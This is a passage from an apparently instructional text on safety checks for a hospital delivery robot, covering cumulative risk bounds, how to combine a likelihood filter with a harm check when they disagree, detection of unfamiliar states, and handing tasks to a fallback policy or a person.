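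The computed risk is never too low if the true outcome probabilities all lie within the assumed bounds and the robot chooses the lowest-risk action from then on. A planner that instead uses the full risk allowance at every step can accumulate much more risk. For example, a limit of 0.1% per action permits a risk of almost 5% over 50 actions. The bounds also have to hold for many states and actions at the same time, which requires more data than a bound for one state and action.

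The shield depends on a complete list of unsafe states and on a description of the current state that includes everything that affects the outcome. If the description leaves out parked beds, 1,500 reversals by day give a reassuring bound that is wrong at night. Adding the beds separates the two situations and shows that the builder has no evidence about reversing towards them. The builder needs to know the hazards but doesn't need to label each action. Inferring constraints from demonstrations could suggest new entries for the list, and someone should check those entries.

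### When familiarity and harm checks disagree

A familiarity check and a harm check can each catch errors that the other misses, but the builder has to decide what happens when only one objects. Suppose the likelihood filter from the 10,000-action example runs beside a harm check that catches 80% of unsafe actions and blocks 1% of safe ones. If their errors are independent, the two obvious ways of combining them give:

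| Rule | False blocks | Unsafe actions caught | Unsafe actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter alone | 200 | 10 | 10 |
| Harm check alone | 100 | 16 | 4 |
| Block if either check objects | 297 | 18 | 2 |
| Block only if both object | 2 | 8 | 12 |

Blocking an action only when both the probability filter and the harm check flag it would make the robot less safe than using the harm check alone. Blocking an action when either one flags it catches two more unsafe actions than the harm check alone, but adds nearly 200 false blocks. The real benefit could be smaller, because two checks trained on the same recordings may miss the same hazards.

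The corridor calls for different responses to different disagreements:

| Proposed action | Likelihood filter | Harm check | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue at full speed towards the blind corner | allowed | high risk | Slow down, and review both the porters' habit and the risk estimate |
| Turn into the ward doorway to let a stretcher pass | forbidden | low risk | Carry it out if the harm check has good evidence for this situation; otherwise use a verified fallback |
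| Cut through the ward while nurses treat a patient on the floor | forbidden | high risk | Block it |
| Continue at the top of an unfamiliar staircase | allowed | low risk | Stop and ask for help, because neither result is reliable |

In the first row, the harm check should have priority, because porters' frequent use of full speed is not evidence against a measured collision risk. The disagreement is still worth investigating, since the harm model may have misclassified a shadow as a person.

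In the doorway, a low probability shouldn't override a reliable estimate that the action is safe. Hard braking and turning into a side room are verified fallbacks, so they can bypass the likelihood filter. For other unlikely actions with a low estimated risk, the robot could slow down while a person reviews the proposed action, and switch to a fallback if the person doesn't answer in time.

In the staircase example, the checks can agree and both be wrong. The harm model may give the top step a low risk while the reference policy gives continuing a high probability, because neither was trained in buildings with stairs. A separate test for new *states* should therefore determine whether either result is used. This test will also flag harmless changes. Among the altered inputs that Keller and colleagues detected almost perfectly, some reduced the policy's task success by less than 20 percentage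 points, while others made it fail completely.

Handing over a task is useful only if the helper does better than the original policy. Keller and colleagues tested this by passing robot tasks to a second policy trained on altered inputs. When they blacked out the camera on the robot's wrist, the second policy succeeded 50% of the time and the original policy never did. When they hid most of the target object from the main camera, the second policy did 9 percentage points worse than the original policy. A remote porter who sees only the robot's obstructed camera image may have the same difficulty, so the hospital might need to send someone to the corridor or provide another camera.

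Each of these responses needs its own test, using labels that the builder did not use to train the harm check. If the training and test labels come from the same incident reports, any hazard missing from the reports will also be missing from the test. The builder can reserve some incident types for testing and ask porters, nurses and cleaners to propose hazards that have never caused a report.
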